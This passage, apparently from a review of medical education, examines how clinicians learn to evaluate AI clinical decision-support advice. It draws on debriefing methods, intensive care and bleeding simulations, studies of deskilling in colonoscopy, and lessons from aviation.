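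SEED could tilt learners towards rejecting advice, because several of its questions ask what the AI may have missed or assumed, and its question about justifying a decision applies when the learner disagrees with the AI. A teacher can correct this by asking, "If you agree with it, how would you justify that?" SEED also starts from a disagreement, so it would never begin in the dangerous case where the learner and the AI both say "pneumonia" and both are wrong. DEFT-AI suits that case better because it can start whenever a learner has used AI.

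Heslin suggests asking the AI why it disagrees with the learner. Its answer can point to a finding the learner overlooked, but a fluent answer can also make a novice more confident in a mistake, as the misleading explanations did in Teng's trial. The learner should check any new claim against the patient's notes.

Both methods are expert proposals. Abdulnour and colleagues drew on earlier research in education and human-AI interaction, and Heslin drew on theories of reasoning and trust, but neither publication tests whether learners make better decisions after these conversations. The comparative evidence covers accuracy cues, warnings, the order of advice and practice with an aid that fails, so it does not show whether one list of debriefing questions works better than another.

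A fair test of debriefing would have to separate discussion from feedback. All learners could work through the same 20 cases and read the same written explanations. Half would then discuss four of the cases with an instructor for 40 minutes, while the other half spent the same time on more cases with written explanations. Both groups would then work through new cases without feedback, with separate scores for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. If the groups did equally well, the school could save its instructors' time.

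### Two debriefings

Until someone runs that trial, instructors have to rely on judgement. The following debriefings use the confused 79-year-old from the set of 20 cases and the patient matched with her. In both cases, the AI tool uses the vital signs and blood results but not the medication list, and reports a low risk of sepsis. The additional clinical details are invented.

The 79-year-old patient has sepsis. Her breathing rate is 26, which is fast, and her pulse is 78. The resident first answered "possible sepsis, take blood cultures." After seeing the AI's wrong advice, "sepsis risk low, 6%," she changed her answer to dehydration and planned to review the patient in the morning.

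The instructor begins with what he saw: "You had planned blood cultures, and you dropped them after the panel appeared. I was concerned, because the patient was breathing 26 times a minute. What was going through your mind?" The resident says she thought she had overreacted, because the patient's pulse was normal and the tool's output was consistent with that.

The instructor asks her to open the medication list, where she finds the beta-blocker and realises that it could be holding the pulse down. He asks whether the tool had taken that into account, and it hadn't. She had counted the normal pulse and the tool's 6% as two separate reasons for reassurance, but he explains that the tool had used the same pulse, so the second reason partly repeated the first. He then asks what evidence would have been independent of the pulse. She suggests the breathing rate, which she already had, and a blood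 lactate level, which she could have ordered.

He then asks what she will do the next time a tool reports a low risk. She says she will check what the tool used and whether anything could have distorted it before she cancels a test. The instructor tells her that her first answer was good and that the patient would have received antibiotics hours earlier if she had kept it.

Another resident might explain the same decision differently. If she didn't know that beta-blockers slow the pulse, she needs a short lesson on the drug. If she doubted the score but felt she had no right to contradict it, the instructor should ask what she would have needed to speak up, and have her practise a sentence she could say to a senior doctor: "The score is low, but she's breathing fast and she's on a beta-blocker. I'd like to treat this as sepsis until we know more."

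**When the advice was right.** The second woman also takes a beta-blocker and is newly confused, but she has no infection. Her breathing rate is 14, and her temperature, blood pressure, white cell count and lactate are normal. She started a sleeping tablet two nights ago. The tool reports a sepsis risk of 7%. The resident rejects the low estimate, diagnoses sepsis and orders antibiotics and two litres of intravenous fluid.

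"You treated her for sepsis although the tool put the risk at 7%," the instructor says. "I wondered whether the last confused patient was on your mind. How did you decide?" The resident replies that this woman is on a beta-blocker too, and that the tool doesn't have that information.

The instructor agrees that this is a good reason to doubt the score and asks, "What could you look at that the beta-blocker doesn't hide?" The resident checks the breathing rate, temperature and lactate and finds nothing abnormal. The instructor then asks what else could have made her confused. The sleeping tablet is two lines below the beta-blocker on the list he had opened. Both residents had stopped reading once they found a reason for their decision, the first to accept the advice and the second to reject it.

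They discuss how the mistake could have harmed the patient. The antibiotics could cause diarrhoea and the fluid could strain her heart, but the larger danger is that she would have taken the tablet again that night and fallen on her way to the bathroom. The resident sums up the lesson as "if the tool is missing something, find out whether it matters." If he had said instead that he stopped trusting the tool after its last mistake, the instructor could have shown him that it was right in 16 of the 20 cases and asked which of those 16 he would have rejected.

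The instructor should also speak to anyone who accepted the low risk of sepsis and sent the woman home without reading her medication list. They were right about sepsis, but she would still be taking the tablet.

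## Simulated wards and clinical teams

The residents in the two sepsis debriefings worked alone from notes that contained every finding they needed. On a real ward, a patient may get worse while the doctor is reading the medication list, and a nurse at another bed may be the only person who knows about the new sleeping tablet.

A physical simulation can reproduce some of this. The learner stands beside a mannequin that breathes and has a pulse, with a monitor showing its vital signs. After seeing the AI's advice, she can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or ring a senior doctor. The instructor can make the patient deteriorate if the learner takes too long. In the written version of the clot case, she reads that the calf is swollen, but in the simulation she has to lift the blanket to find out, and decide whether she has time to do so while the patient's oxygen level is falling.

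### A realistic room and a realistic AI

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the situation it stands for. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue that fidelity should extend beyond the room to the AI. Its communication style, delays, expressions of uncertainty and ways of failing should match those of real clinical systems.

A hospital sepsis score that refreshes once an hour may still show a low risk for a patient who collapsed ten minutes ago. Another tool might show the same confident percentage when half the blood results are missing. If the simulated tool always answers immediately in one clear sentence, learners never practise acting without it or noticing that its answer is out of date.

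The fidelity of the AI and the fidelity of the clinical setting can vary separately. An instructor could run the hospital's real software beside a volunteer lying on a table, or show scripted advice in an exact copy of an intensive care unit. She needs a realistic AI more than a realistic room to teach the typical errors of a particular tool, and believable colleagues to teach a nurse to contradict a doctor.

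### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) combined a realistic room with a scripted AI. They tested 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulation centre in London. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, all represented by a mannequin, and had a monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. An experimenter played the nurse and gave standard answers to questions.

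Each physician assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI's doses, and the physician could revise their own. Physicians also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, and whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The last question was meant to separate doses a physician merely disagreed with from doses that seemed dangerous.

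The first recommendation was always safe, and two of the next five were unsafe. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, but told the physicians that the AI had performed well on past records and that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

Since experts don't agree on the best doses in sepsis, Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as extreme under- or overdosing. One example was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. Intensive care specialists who did not take part in the experiment checked the scenarios. They only had to agree on what a doctor should not give, which is easier than agreeing on the right dose.

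The drawback is that all the errors were large. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may overstate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. A dose that was 30% too high would be harder to notice and might still harm the patient.

| After seeing the advice | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a senior opinion | 36% | 57% |
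| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average change in vasopressor dose | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

The physicians stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 83%. The study's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% because it also counts about seven cases in which the physician let the advice stand but asked for a senior opinion. Counting those cases as rejections assumes the senior doctor would have caught the error. The abstract also compares the 92% with a 29% rejection rate for safe advice, but the 29% excludes requests for help. Including them would raise it to somewhere between 36% and 65%.

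Stopping 29% of safe recommendations would be a serious problem with a tool that made fewer unsafe ones. If only one recommendation in 50 were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did here, they would stop about 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Some of the physicians' decisions to stop safe recommendations were probably reasonable, though, because their own first choices for the same patient varied widely.

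Unsafe advice could also influence physicians who rejected it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance between the physician's first dose and the AI's dose that the physician then moved:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

A physician who starts at a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has moved 20% of the way. By this measure, safe and unsafe advice did not clearly differ in how much they influenced physicians. The unsafe doses were further from what physicians would have chosen, so moving even a small part of the way toward them could change treatment a lot. An instructor who recorded only whether a learner stopped the advice would miss this change.

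The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which may have limited the danger. Requests for senior help rose from 40% before the AI's advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior physicians, with less than five years' experience in intensive care, asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). But the simulation didn't include a senior doctor for them to consult, so it didn't test whether the conversation would have gone well.

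In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped the unsafe advice but then agreed to let it go ahead. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the tool's benefits, limits and legal position might have prevented these reversals, but they didn't test one.

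The physicians were also under no time pressure, and each made a single treatment decision per patient instead of following the patient over several hours. They stopped extreme doses at a high rate in a quiet room, but might not do so on a busy night. The study did not test whether practice improves judgement.

### What the physicians looked at

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 when it was safe. Physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

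The physicians may not have needed to recheck the chart, because they had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out at once. A subtler error might send a careful physician back to the chart, and a simulation with both kinds of error could test this.

The AI screen also showed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

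Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. Since every physician saw all four explanations with every recommendation, the study can't show whether explanations made unsafe advice easier or harder to reject.

### Decision support for a bleeding patient

*Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized simulation at Yale that used working software instead of scripted advice. Twelve teams, made up of 15 resident doctors and 16 medical students, treated a mannequin with suspected bleeding from the upper gut, while a specialist voiced the patient through a loudspeaker.

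Every team had a dashboard with a machine-learning estimate of the patient's risk of needing hospital treatment or dying within 30 days. Randomly chosen teams also had GutGPT, a chatbot that could explain the estimate and use clinical guidelines to answer questions. In three cases, the teams decided whether to discharge, observe or admit the patient. The researchers then randomized the teams again for two cases about treatment. Both groups had the risk estimate throughout, so the trial compared two ways of presenting AI advice and had no group without AI.

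The 22 participants who answered the usability questions rated ease of use at 0.75 and their confidence in using the system at 0.35, on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. Nine people found the dashboard's graphs hard to interpret. Some chatbot users didn't know what to ask it, retyped data it already had, or asked for a standard bleeding score that it couldn't calculate. An emergency resident thought the replies would take too long to read on a shift. None of these problems would have shown up with a scripted AI that gave one simple sentence per case.

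Participants said they trusted answers more when the chatbot cited its sources, although citations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Some students compared GutGPT to a consultant or an attending physician, while residents more often called it a partner. One student reported adopting its suggestions even when they conflicted with the student's own judgement. Half of the residents who led teams said its recommendations had not affected their decisions.

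Chan, You and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT*, reported interim results for 55 participants in the same trial. Trust and the intention to use such tools rose in both groups, and perceived ease of use rose most with the chatbot. A conference abstract, *Impact of artificial intelligence systems for upper gastrointestinal bleeding on clinician trust*, also describes improvement on almost all measures in both groups. Scores on a test of bleeding management generally rose in both groups. Chan and colleagues did no statistical testing, and no group skipped the simulation, so the higher scores might have come from taking the test twice.

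Neither paper reports how often the teams made the right decision, although the trial's registry record, as Syfrah reproduces it, lists correct triage as a planned outcome. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligent Clinical Decision Support System Simulation Center Study for Technology Acceptance*, the trial finished in December 2024 with 106 participants. Rajashekar and colleagues had calculated that they needed 85 participants in each group to measure acceptance of the technology reliably.

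A score for decision quality would also have to count unnecessary admissions. The researchers set the model's threshold to catch 99% of patients who would need hospital treatment. At that setting, the model correctly labelled only 46% of the other patients as very low risk in one test and 33% in another. A team that always followed the model would rarely send home someone in danger, but would admit many people who could safely go home.

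In each team, the most senior member operated the software while the others questioned and examined the patient. One junior doctor said, "I let [the senior team member] deal with the model." This division of work resembles that of a real team, and it means the person reading the AI's advice may not be the one who found the evidence against it.

### Should the team include the AI?

Shaikh and Eppich argue that simulation should treat AI as a member of the clinical team. In most current simulations, they write, AI generates scenarios or analyses performance but takes no part in patient care. They expect clinicians to work with systems that make recommendations during care and adapt to the team's decisions, and they want teams to rehearse working with them.

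Shaikh and Eppich argue for a programme of research and teaching, but do not report a trial. Their case is based partly on how people talk to machines. In earlier research that they cite, members of teams with an AI fell back on short, task-focused exchanges, so clinicians may never ask for information that the AI holds. They also point out that the standard rating scales for clinical teamwork assess how people interact with one another, and do not measure the quality of a decision to override an AI.

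The closest evidence on whole teams comes from Switzerland. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four. Each team treated a critically ill mannequin using a ventilator that adjusted itself to the patient's breathing. The researchers classed the ventilator as an AI agent, recorded each action and analysed what tended to follow it.

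In the 22 higher-performing teams, members were especially likely to suggest a new diagnosis or voice a doubt just after looking something up on the ventilator. The lower-performing teams did not clearly show this pattern, although they consulted the ventilator about as often. After someone asked a human colleague for information, new diagnoses were less likely than expected in both groups.

Bienefeld and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can help people to speak up. It could equally mean that skilled clinicians make better use of a ventilator screen. People usually respond to a colleague's question with an answer or another question, which may be why a new diagnosis seldom came next. The ventilator gave the teams physiological data with no deliberate errors, so the study provides little evidence of how a team handles a wrong recommendation.

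Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026), in *The AI Colleague*, propose adding AI to interprofessional education, in which students or staff from different professions train together. In one of their example cases, an AI sepsis alert flags a patient who seems comfortable to both the nurse and the doctor. The doctor wants to dismiss the alert, and the nurse asks for a reason that she can record. They also borrow the "two-challenge rule" from an established teamwork course. Anyone with a safety concern must voice it at least twice, then take it to someone else if nobody acknowledges it.

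### A nurse, a junior doctor and an absent senior

In an invented case, a 66-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery when his blood pressure drops to 82/50 and his pulse rises to 118. Using the charted vital signs and blood results, an AI tool estimates an 88% chance of sepsis and recommends starting antibiotics. The junior doctor agrees. The nurse thinks the man is bleeding, because she has just found 400 ml of fresh blood in his wound drain, which she hasn't charted yet. The senior surgeon is operating on another patient.

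In a written case, the doctor would read about the blood in the drain and be tested on whether he gave it enough weight. On a simulated ward he doesn't know about it, so the patient's safety depends on whether the nurse tells him, whether he listens and whether one of them rings the operating theatre.

Shaikh and Eppich recommend a briefing before the scenario on the AI's role, scope and known limits. This would help here because the team would learn that the tool uses only charted data. The two-challenge rule would help too. The nurse could say, "There's 400 ml of fresh blood in the drain. I think he's bleeding." If the doctor answers that the tool gives an 88% chance of sepsis, she could reply, "It doesn't have the drain volume. I'm worried, and I want the surgeon to know now." If he still hesitates, she calls the surgeon herself.

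The comparison with a teammate fails when there is a disagreement. A second doctor at the bedside would hear the nurse and could reconsider, but the tool's estimate would stay at 88% until somebody entered the drain volume, and perhaps even afterwards if the tool doesn't use it. The junior doctor might also count the tool as a vote and conclude that the nurse is outnumbered two to one, even though he and the tool are relying on the same pulse and blood pressure.

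The example is a good reason to train the whole team on cases that include AI advice, but not to call the software a member of the team. The briefing, the challenges and the phone call would work as well if everyone called it a program.

The instructor also needs a matched case in which the tool is right. The patient could have a temperature of 39.1°C, a stable blood count and only 40 ml of old, bloodstained fluid in the drain. If the nurse still suspects bleeding, the doctor should check the drain, explain why he thinks the cause is infection and start the antibiotics.

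### Who is responsible?

The main objection to calling software a teammate is that it can blur responsibility. If the man bleeds to death, a note reading "AI team member advised antibiotics" could lead readers to think the software shares the blame. The software holds no licence and cannot answer for the decision, whereas the doctor who prescribed can, as can the people who arranged the senior cover or installed a tool that ignores drain volumes.

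Yuh and colleagues accept much of this, conceding that the word "colleague" can deflect responsibility and encourage people to imagine that the system understands what it produces. Their definition keeps accountability entirely human. They defend the word as a provocation for teachers, because treating AI like another stethoscope would hide its effects on who speaks and whom the team believes. They think the metaphor is worth keeping only if it makes AI easier to question.

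Whether it does is an empirical question. The students who compared GutGPT to an attending physician were describing something a junior would hesitate to contradict. Researchers could randomly assign teams to a briefing that introduces the same tool as either "your AI colleague" or "a computer program," then run the bleeding case and its matched partner. They would compare how often each group followed right and wrong advice, how soon someone objected, and whom the team named as responsible. Until someone runs that experiment, "a computer program" seems the safer description.

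### Debriefing a team

A team debriefing has to reconstruct what each person knew and when, as well as why the prescriber made the decision. In the bleeding case, the instructor could ask the nurse to speak first, before the doctor's account makes hers harder to give. Useful questions would include:

- When did each of you first see the AI's advice?
- Who knew about the blood in the drain, and who thought the tool had that information?
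- What made it hard to raise the concern a second time?
- What would you have told the surgeon in one sentence?

Video helps teams review a scenario, because people often disagree about whether somebody spoke up. The Swiss teams watched recordings of their own scenarios with trained instructors. An instructor can also time the gap between the AI's advice and the first objection, and between that objection and the call for help. If the nurse objected after 30 seconds and the doctor rang the surgeon eight minutes later, the team should discuss that delay. If the nurse never spoke up, teaching the doctor to read percentages more carefully would not solve the problem.

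Yuh and colleagues recommend that the debriefing also cover documentation. For this patient, the team could practise writing a note such as "Tool suggests sepsis; 400 ml fresh blood in drain, not included in its data; treating as bleeding, surgeon called." A doctor arriving an hour later could then see the advice and why the team rejected it.

### Cost and repetition

Simulation centres vary in price, so hours are a rough way to compare them with written cases. In Festor's study, each physician spent about an hour on six patients and saw two unsafe recommendations. At that rate, a school would need 48 hours in the simulation suite to collect 96 responses to wrong advice, with one person playing the nurse and another recording the answers.

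The same 288 decisions would take about eight and a half hours of learners' time as written cases, based on the median of 106 seconds per decision in the 2026 sepsis study. A class of 24 working at the same time could finish in 21 minutes. Team scenarios provide even fewer decisions. Each Swiss team of four learners completed one scenario, making one set of decisions together about one patient, and four instructors ran the sessions.

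Written cases are better than simulated wards for practising how to judge many recommendations and for scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately. A school can reserve the simulated ward for skills that can't be tested on paper, such as interrupting a doctor or deciding when to stop checking and act. Yuh and colleagues suggest adding an AI output with a built-in error to a scenario the institution already runs. For a hospital with yearly team training, most of the extra cost would then come from writing the advice and preparing the instructors. Staff could also rehearse the nurse's two challenges around a table, with a telephone and no mannequin.

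To test whether the simulation suite changes physicians' decisions, researchers could randomly assign them to assess Festor's six patients either on paper or in the suite, with the same advice and time limit. If both groups stopped the same share of unsafe doses and the same share of safe ones, schools could teach clinicians to judge doses on paper and use the suite for teamwork.

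## Whether the learning carries over to patient care

An emergency medicine resident who works through the set of 20 cases may learn to look for findings that the AI tool never received, such as the breathless woman's swollen calf. Her patients benefit only if she also does this outside the exercise. Transfer, the carrying over of what someone learned in simulation, has four steps:

- to new cases, such as a man whose only sign of a clot in the lung is a fainting fit
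- to a later date, perhaps six months after the course
- to a different AI system, after the hospital replaces the tool she practised with
- to real patients, when she is tired and four other people are waiting

### New cases and later dates

Researchers have most often tested whether learning carries over to new cases, because this only requires holding some cases back for the final test. Studies by He and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both found small gains on images that learners had not seen before. Learning to catch an AI's errors seems to carry over less widely. In Bahner's experiment, practice with faults that the system had missed did not help students reject a false diagnosis. Similarly, a resident who has learned to read the examination note may still overlook an out-of-date blood result.

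Few studies have left much time between practice and test. The students who used Iliad saw each practised diagnosis again about a week later. In the fetal ultrasound trial, Zhang and colleagues tracked two junior radiologists through four weekly exams. The one who practised with AI scored 87.5%, 95.5%, 95.0% and 96.0%, and the one who practised without it scored 88.5%, 87.0%, 83.5% and 94.0%. Zhang and colleagues say the radiologist who used AI showed better retention, but both radiologists practised again before each exam, and their final scores were two points apart. To measure retention, researchers would have to stop the practice for several months and then test both groups on new cases.

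People who work with AI for weeks do not necessarily get better at working without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test people after AI help ends, describes a repeated-session study by Rani and colleagues. Participants did better while they had AI, but their accuracy before receiving help did not clearly improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI fell over the weeks. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the fall may have had another cause, such as boredom.

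### When the AI system changes

None of the practice trials trained learners on one AI system and tested them on another. This is a concern because how much a clinician should trust an AI depends on how often it is right. In the earlier example, the trusting and sceptical clinicians were equally accurate when the AI was right 75% of the time. If a resident practises with a tool that is right 60% of the time and learns to behave like the sceptic, she gets 79% of her decisions right, compared with 73% for the trusting clinician.

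The hospital then installs a tool that is right 95% of the time. If the resident behaves as before, she gets about 84% of decisions right, while the trusting clinician gets about 92%. Her scepticism, which used to prevent six mistakes in every 100 decisions, now causes eight. A resident who learned to trust a strong tool and then moved to a hospital with a weak one would accept too many wrong recommendations.

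She might adjust after seeing the new tool at work, but the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues are a reason not to count on it. Their physicians still believed a false AI label after seeing what happened to 60 patients.

AI systems also change quickly. Within about a year, the Lahore researchers used GPT-4o in one trial of wrong advice and ChatGPT-5.1 in the next. In the randomized part of *First, do NOHARM*, 101 American physicians worked with GPT-5.4, with no AI, or with any tools they liked. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but only some of the tools they chose themselves were associated with better performance. An instructor therefore can't give learners one accuracy figure for "AI".

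How much AI helps with even a single task may depend on the product and its version. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes two analyses of AI for colonoscopy, each covering 48 randomized trials. One found that two products helped doctors detect more of a particular precancerous growth, while the other found no clear benefit from any product. The review gives possible differences between software versions as one reason nobody can yet say which product is best.

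Some of what a resident learns should survive a change of software, and some will not.

| Habits that may last | Beliefs that may go out of date |
|---|---|
| Form a view before reading the advice | "It's right about 80% of the time" |
| Check each claim against the patient | "It misses clots" |
| Ask what information the tool used | "It can't read the notes" |
| Find out whether a gap matters for this patient | "Anything above 90% is safe" |

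*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends teaching several such habits, including making a first assessment without AI and pausing when the advice conflicts with bedside findings. It is reasonable to expect these habits to work with any tool, though no trial has shown that they do. They also take time, and doctors need to know roughly how often the tool is wrong to judge how much checking is worthwhile. So when the software changes, the hospital should tell staff how accurate the new version is and what information it uses.

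To test for this problem, researchers could train half a class with a tool that is right 60% of the time and half with one that is right 95% of the time, then give everyone new cases with the stronger tool. If the learners who trained with the weaker tool rejected more of the correct advice, their suspicion would have carried over. Researchers could also show half of each group the stronger tool's accuracy figures before the new cases, to test whether seeing them is enough to correct that suspicion.

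### From simulation to real patients

The teams of He, Zhang and Bahner did not follow their participants into clinical work. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of dental education, also included no studies that followed learners from practice with AI to meetings with real patients.

The nearest evidence comes from clinicians who learned on the job. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a program that checked clinicians' work during real visits and gave a red alert when it found a problem. Over time, the clinicians who had the program made fewer of the common mistakes that triggered its first alert. They seem to have learned from earlier alerts to avoid these mistakes before the program flagged them. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved began making more of these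 mistakes again towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect they were paying little attention to the program.

This is encouraging evidence that feedback from AI can change care, but the clinicians had not practised on simulated cases first. Like Iliad's agreement score, the measure can't show whether clinicians learned to ignore the program when it was wrong, because it counts what the program flagged as a problem.

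A hospital could test whether the learning carries over to patient care by randomly assigning new residents to practise on the 20 cases with or without the AI advice, and giving both groups feedback. For the next year, it would record its real AI tool's advice for each patient, the resident's decision, and the patient's later test results.

### A year of AI use, as students rated it

*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) followed students through a year of hospital work with AI, but relied on questionnaires. The fourth- and fifth-year students, from three Chinese medical universities, worked under supervision with AI that marked findings on scans and suggested diagnoses. Of the 450 who began, 372 completed the questionnaires at the start, after six months and after 12 months.

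On seven-point scales, students' average ratings rose from 3.12 to 5.41 for taking part in AI-assisted diagnosis, from 3.45 to 5.67 for AI literacy, and from 4.23 to 4.78 for critical thinking. Students who used AI more at the start tended to rate their critical thinking higher a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier ratings. However, a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to rate their critical thinking only about 0.15 points higher.

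Nobody tested the students' decisions. The critical thinking questionnaire asked how much they agreed with statements such as "I systematically evaluate the evidence before reaching diagnostic conclusions." A student can agree with that and still accept the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia without reading about the patient's swollen calf. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians likewise reported less trust in wrong advice but often accepted it.

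The two questionnaires also overlapped. On the one about AI use, students reported how far they critically evaluated the AI's recommendations, so those who saw themselves as critical thinkers would tend to score highly on both. All the students had access to AI, so the survey can't show whether a year on the wards without it would have raised their ratings just as much.

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI literacy accounts for 38% of the link between AI use and critical thinking, but their estimates give 60% (an indirect effect of 0.142 out of a total of 0.237). They acknowledge that the survey can't establish cause and effect, and call for records of AI use and direct tests of diagnostic reasoning.

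### Do clinicians lose skill when they use AI?

Clinicians need their own skill to catch an AI's errors, so a resident who learned to override wrong advice could lose that ability if regular AI use weakened her clinical skills. The most discussed evidence on this comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies during the three months before AI came into routine use. During the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

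Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, explains that the endoscopists had AI on some days but not others. They may have become less attentive on the days without it. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several published objections: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, the researchers did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not clearly fall. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Lenharo that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

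Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no clear loss of skill, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
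|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced Norwegians may have improved over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing access to AI.

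Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Polish endoscopists were closer to the position of clinicians whose hospital software breaks down for a day. Neither study reports how often endoscopists found polyps that a running AI had missed, which is closer to the skill that cases with wrong advice are meant to teach.

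Experiments outside medicine provide stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new. Lenharo describes a randomized trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. The AI's design also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a school mathematics experiment in which an AI tutor that guided students step by step largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI caused.

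These results may be more relevant to medical students than to consultants. But *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that experienced clinicians can know little about a particular presentation, so they too may fail to learn if they leave the reasoning to an AI.

### What medicine can borrow from aviation

For decades, pilots have had to keep up their manual skills while automation does much of the flying. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), who include doctors and flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, consider what medicine could learn from this. They report that European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. For clinicians, they propose simulations in which the AI fails, unannounced breaks from AI, a minimum amount of unaided practice, and regular measurement of performance.

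The comparison holds best for rare failures. In both professions, software that nearly always works gives people little practice at noticing when it doesn't, and a simulator can provide that practice without endangering anyone. Bahner's experiment supports repeated drills if they cover several kinds of failure. The argument for formal assessment also holds, because a hospital can't know whether its doctors' unaided skills are declining unless it measures them. Ong and colleagues give an example from British diabetic eye screening, where image graders regularly take accuracy tests.

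A surprise break from AI measures only unaided performance. The doctor has no advice to follow or reject, so one who passes this test could still defer to wrong advice the next day. Unaided practice on real patients may also lead to more missed polyps. The inexperienced Norwegians found a polyp in about eight more colonoscopies per 100 when they had AI. A hospital could avoid most of these misses by using recorded procedures for the practice.

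The comparison with flight training is weaker for deciding what counts as a mistake. An instructor who switches off a simulated engine knows what has failed, but intensive care specialists may disagree about whether a patient with sepsis needs more fluid. A flight simulator can also show a pilot the result within minutes, while clinicians may not discover a missed diagnosis for months.

A pilot who no longer understands what the automation is doing can reduce it step by step or turn it off. A doctor can close the AI panel, but she will still remember its diagnosis of pneumonia. If the AI is usually more accurate than she is, working without it may not be safer.

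Pilots must not use automatic landing systems outside stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind. Ong and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether engineers can set equally clear limits for generative AI. A supplier may also update a hospital's model between training sessions, so a drill built around the old version's errors could teach doctors to look for problems that no longer exist.

Airline travel has become much safer, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from simulator training, because aviation also has standardised aircraft and better-funded central regulation. Medicine can reasonably copy the practice of rehearsing failures, but it would need its own trials to decide how many hours of simulation are worthwhile.

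### What an examination would need

The closest thing to a test of this skill was in a revision lecture at Imperial College London. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, showed final-year students ten exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5, five of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Among the 148 students who agreed to take part in the research, the median share who judged an answer correctly was 61%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The median was 56% when the researchers excluded students whose reasons were vague or inaccurate.

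On average, 71% of students recognised the mistake in each of the five wrong answers, but only 57% accepted each of the five right ones. At these rates, students judging an AI that was right nine times in ten would be correct about 58% of the time. The students knew they were looking for mistakes, which may have made them suspicious. The response rate also fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last. Judging an exam answer is also easier to score than treating a patient.

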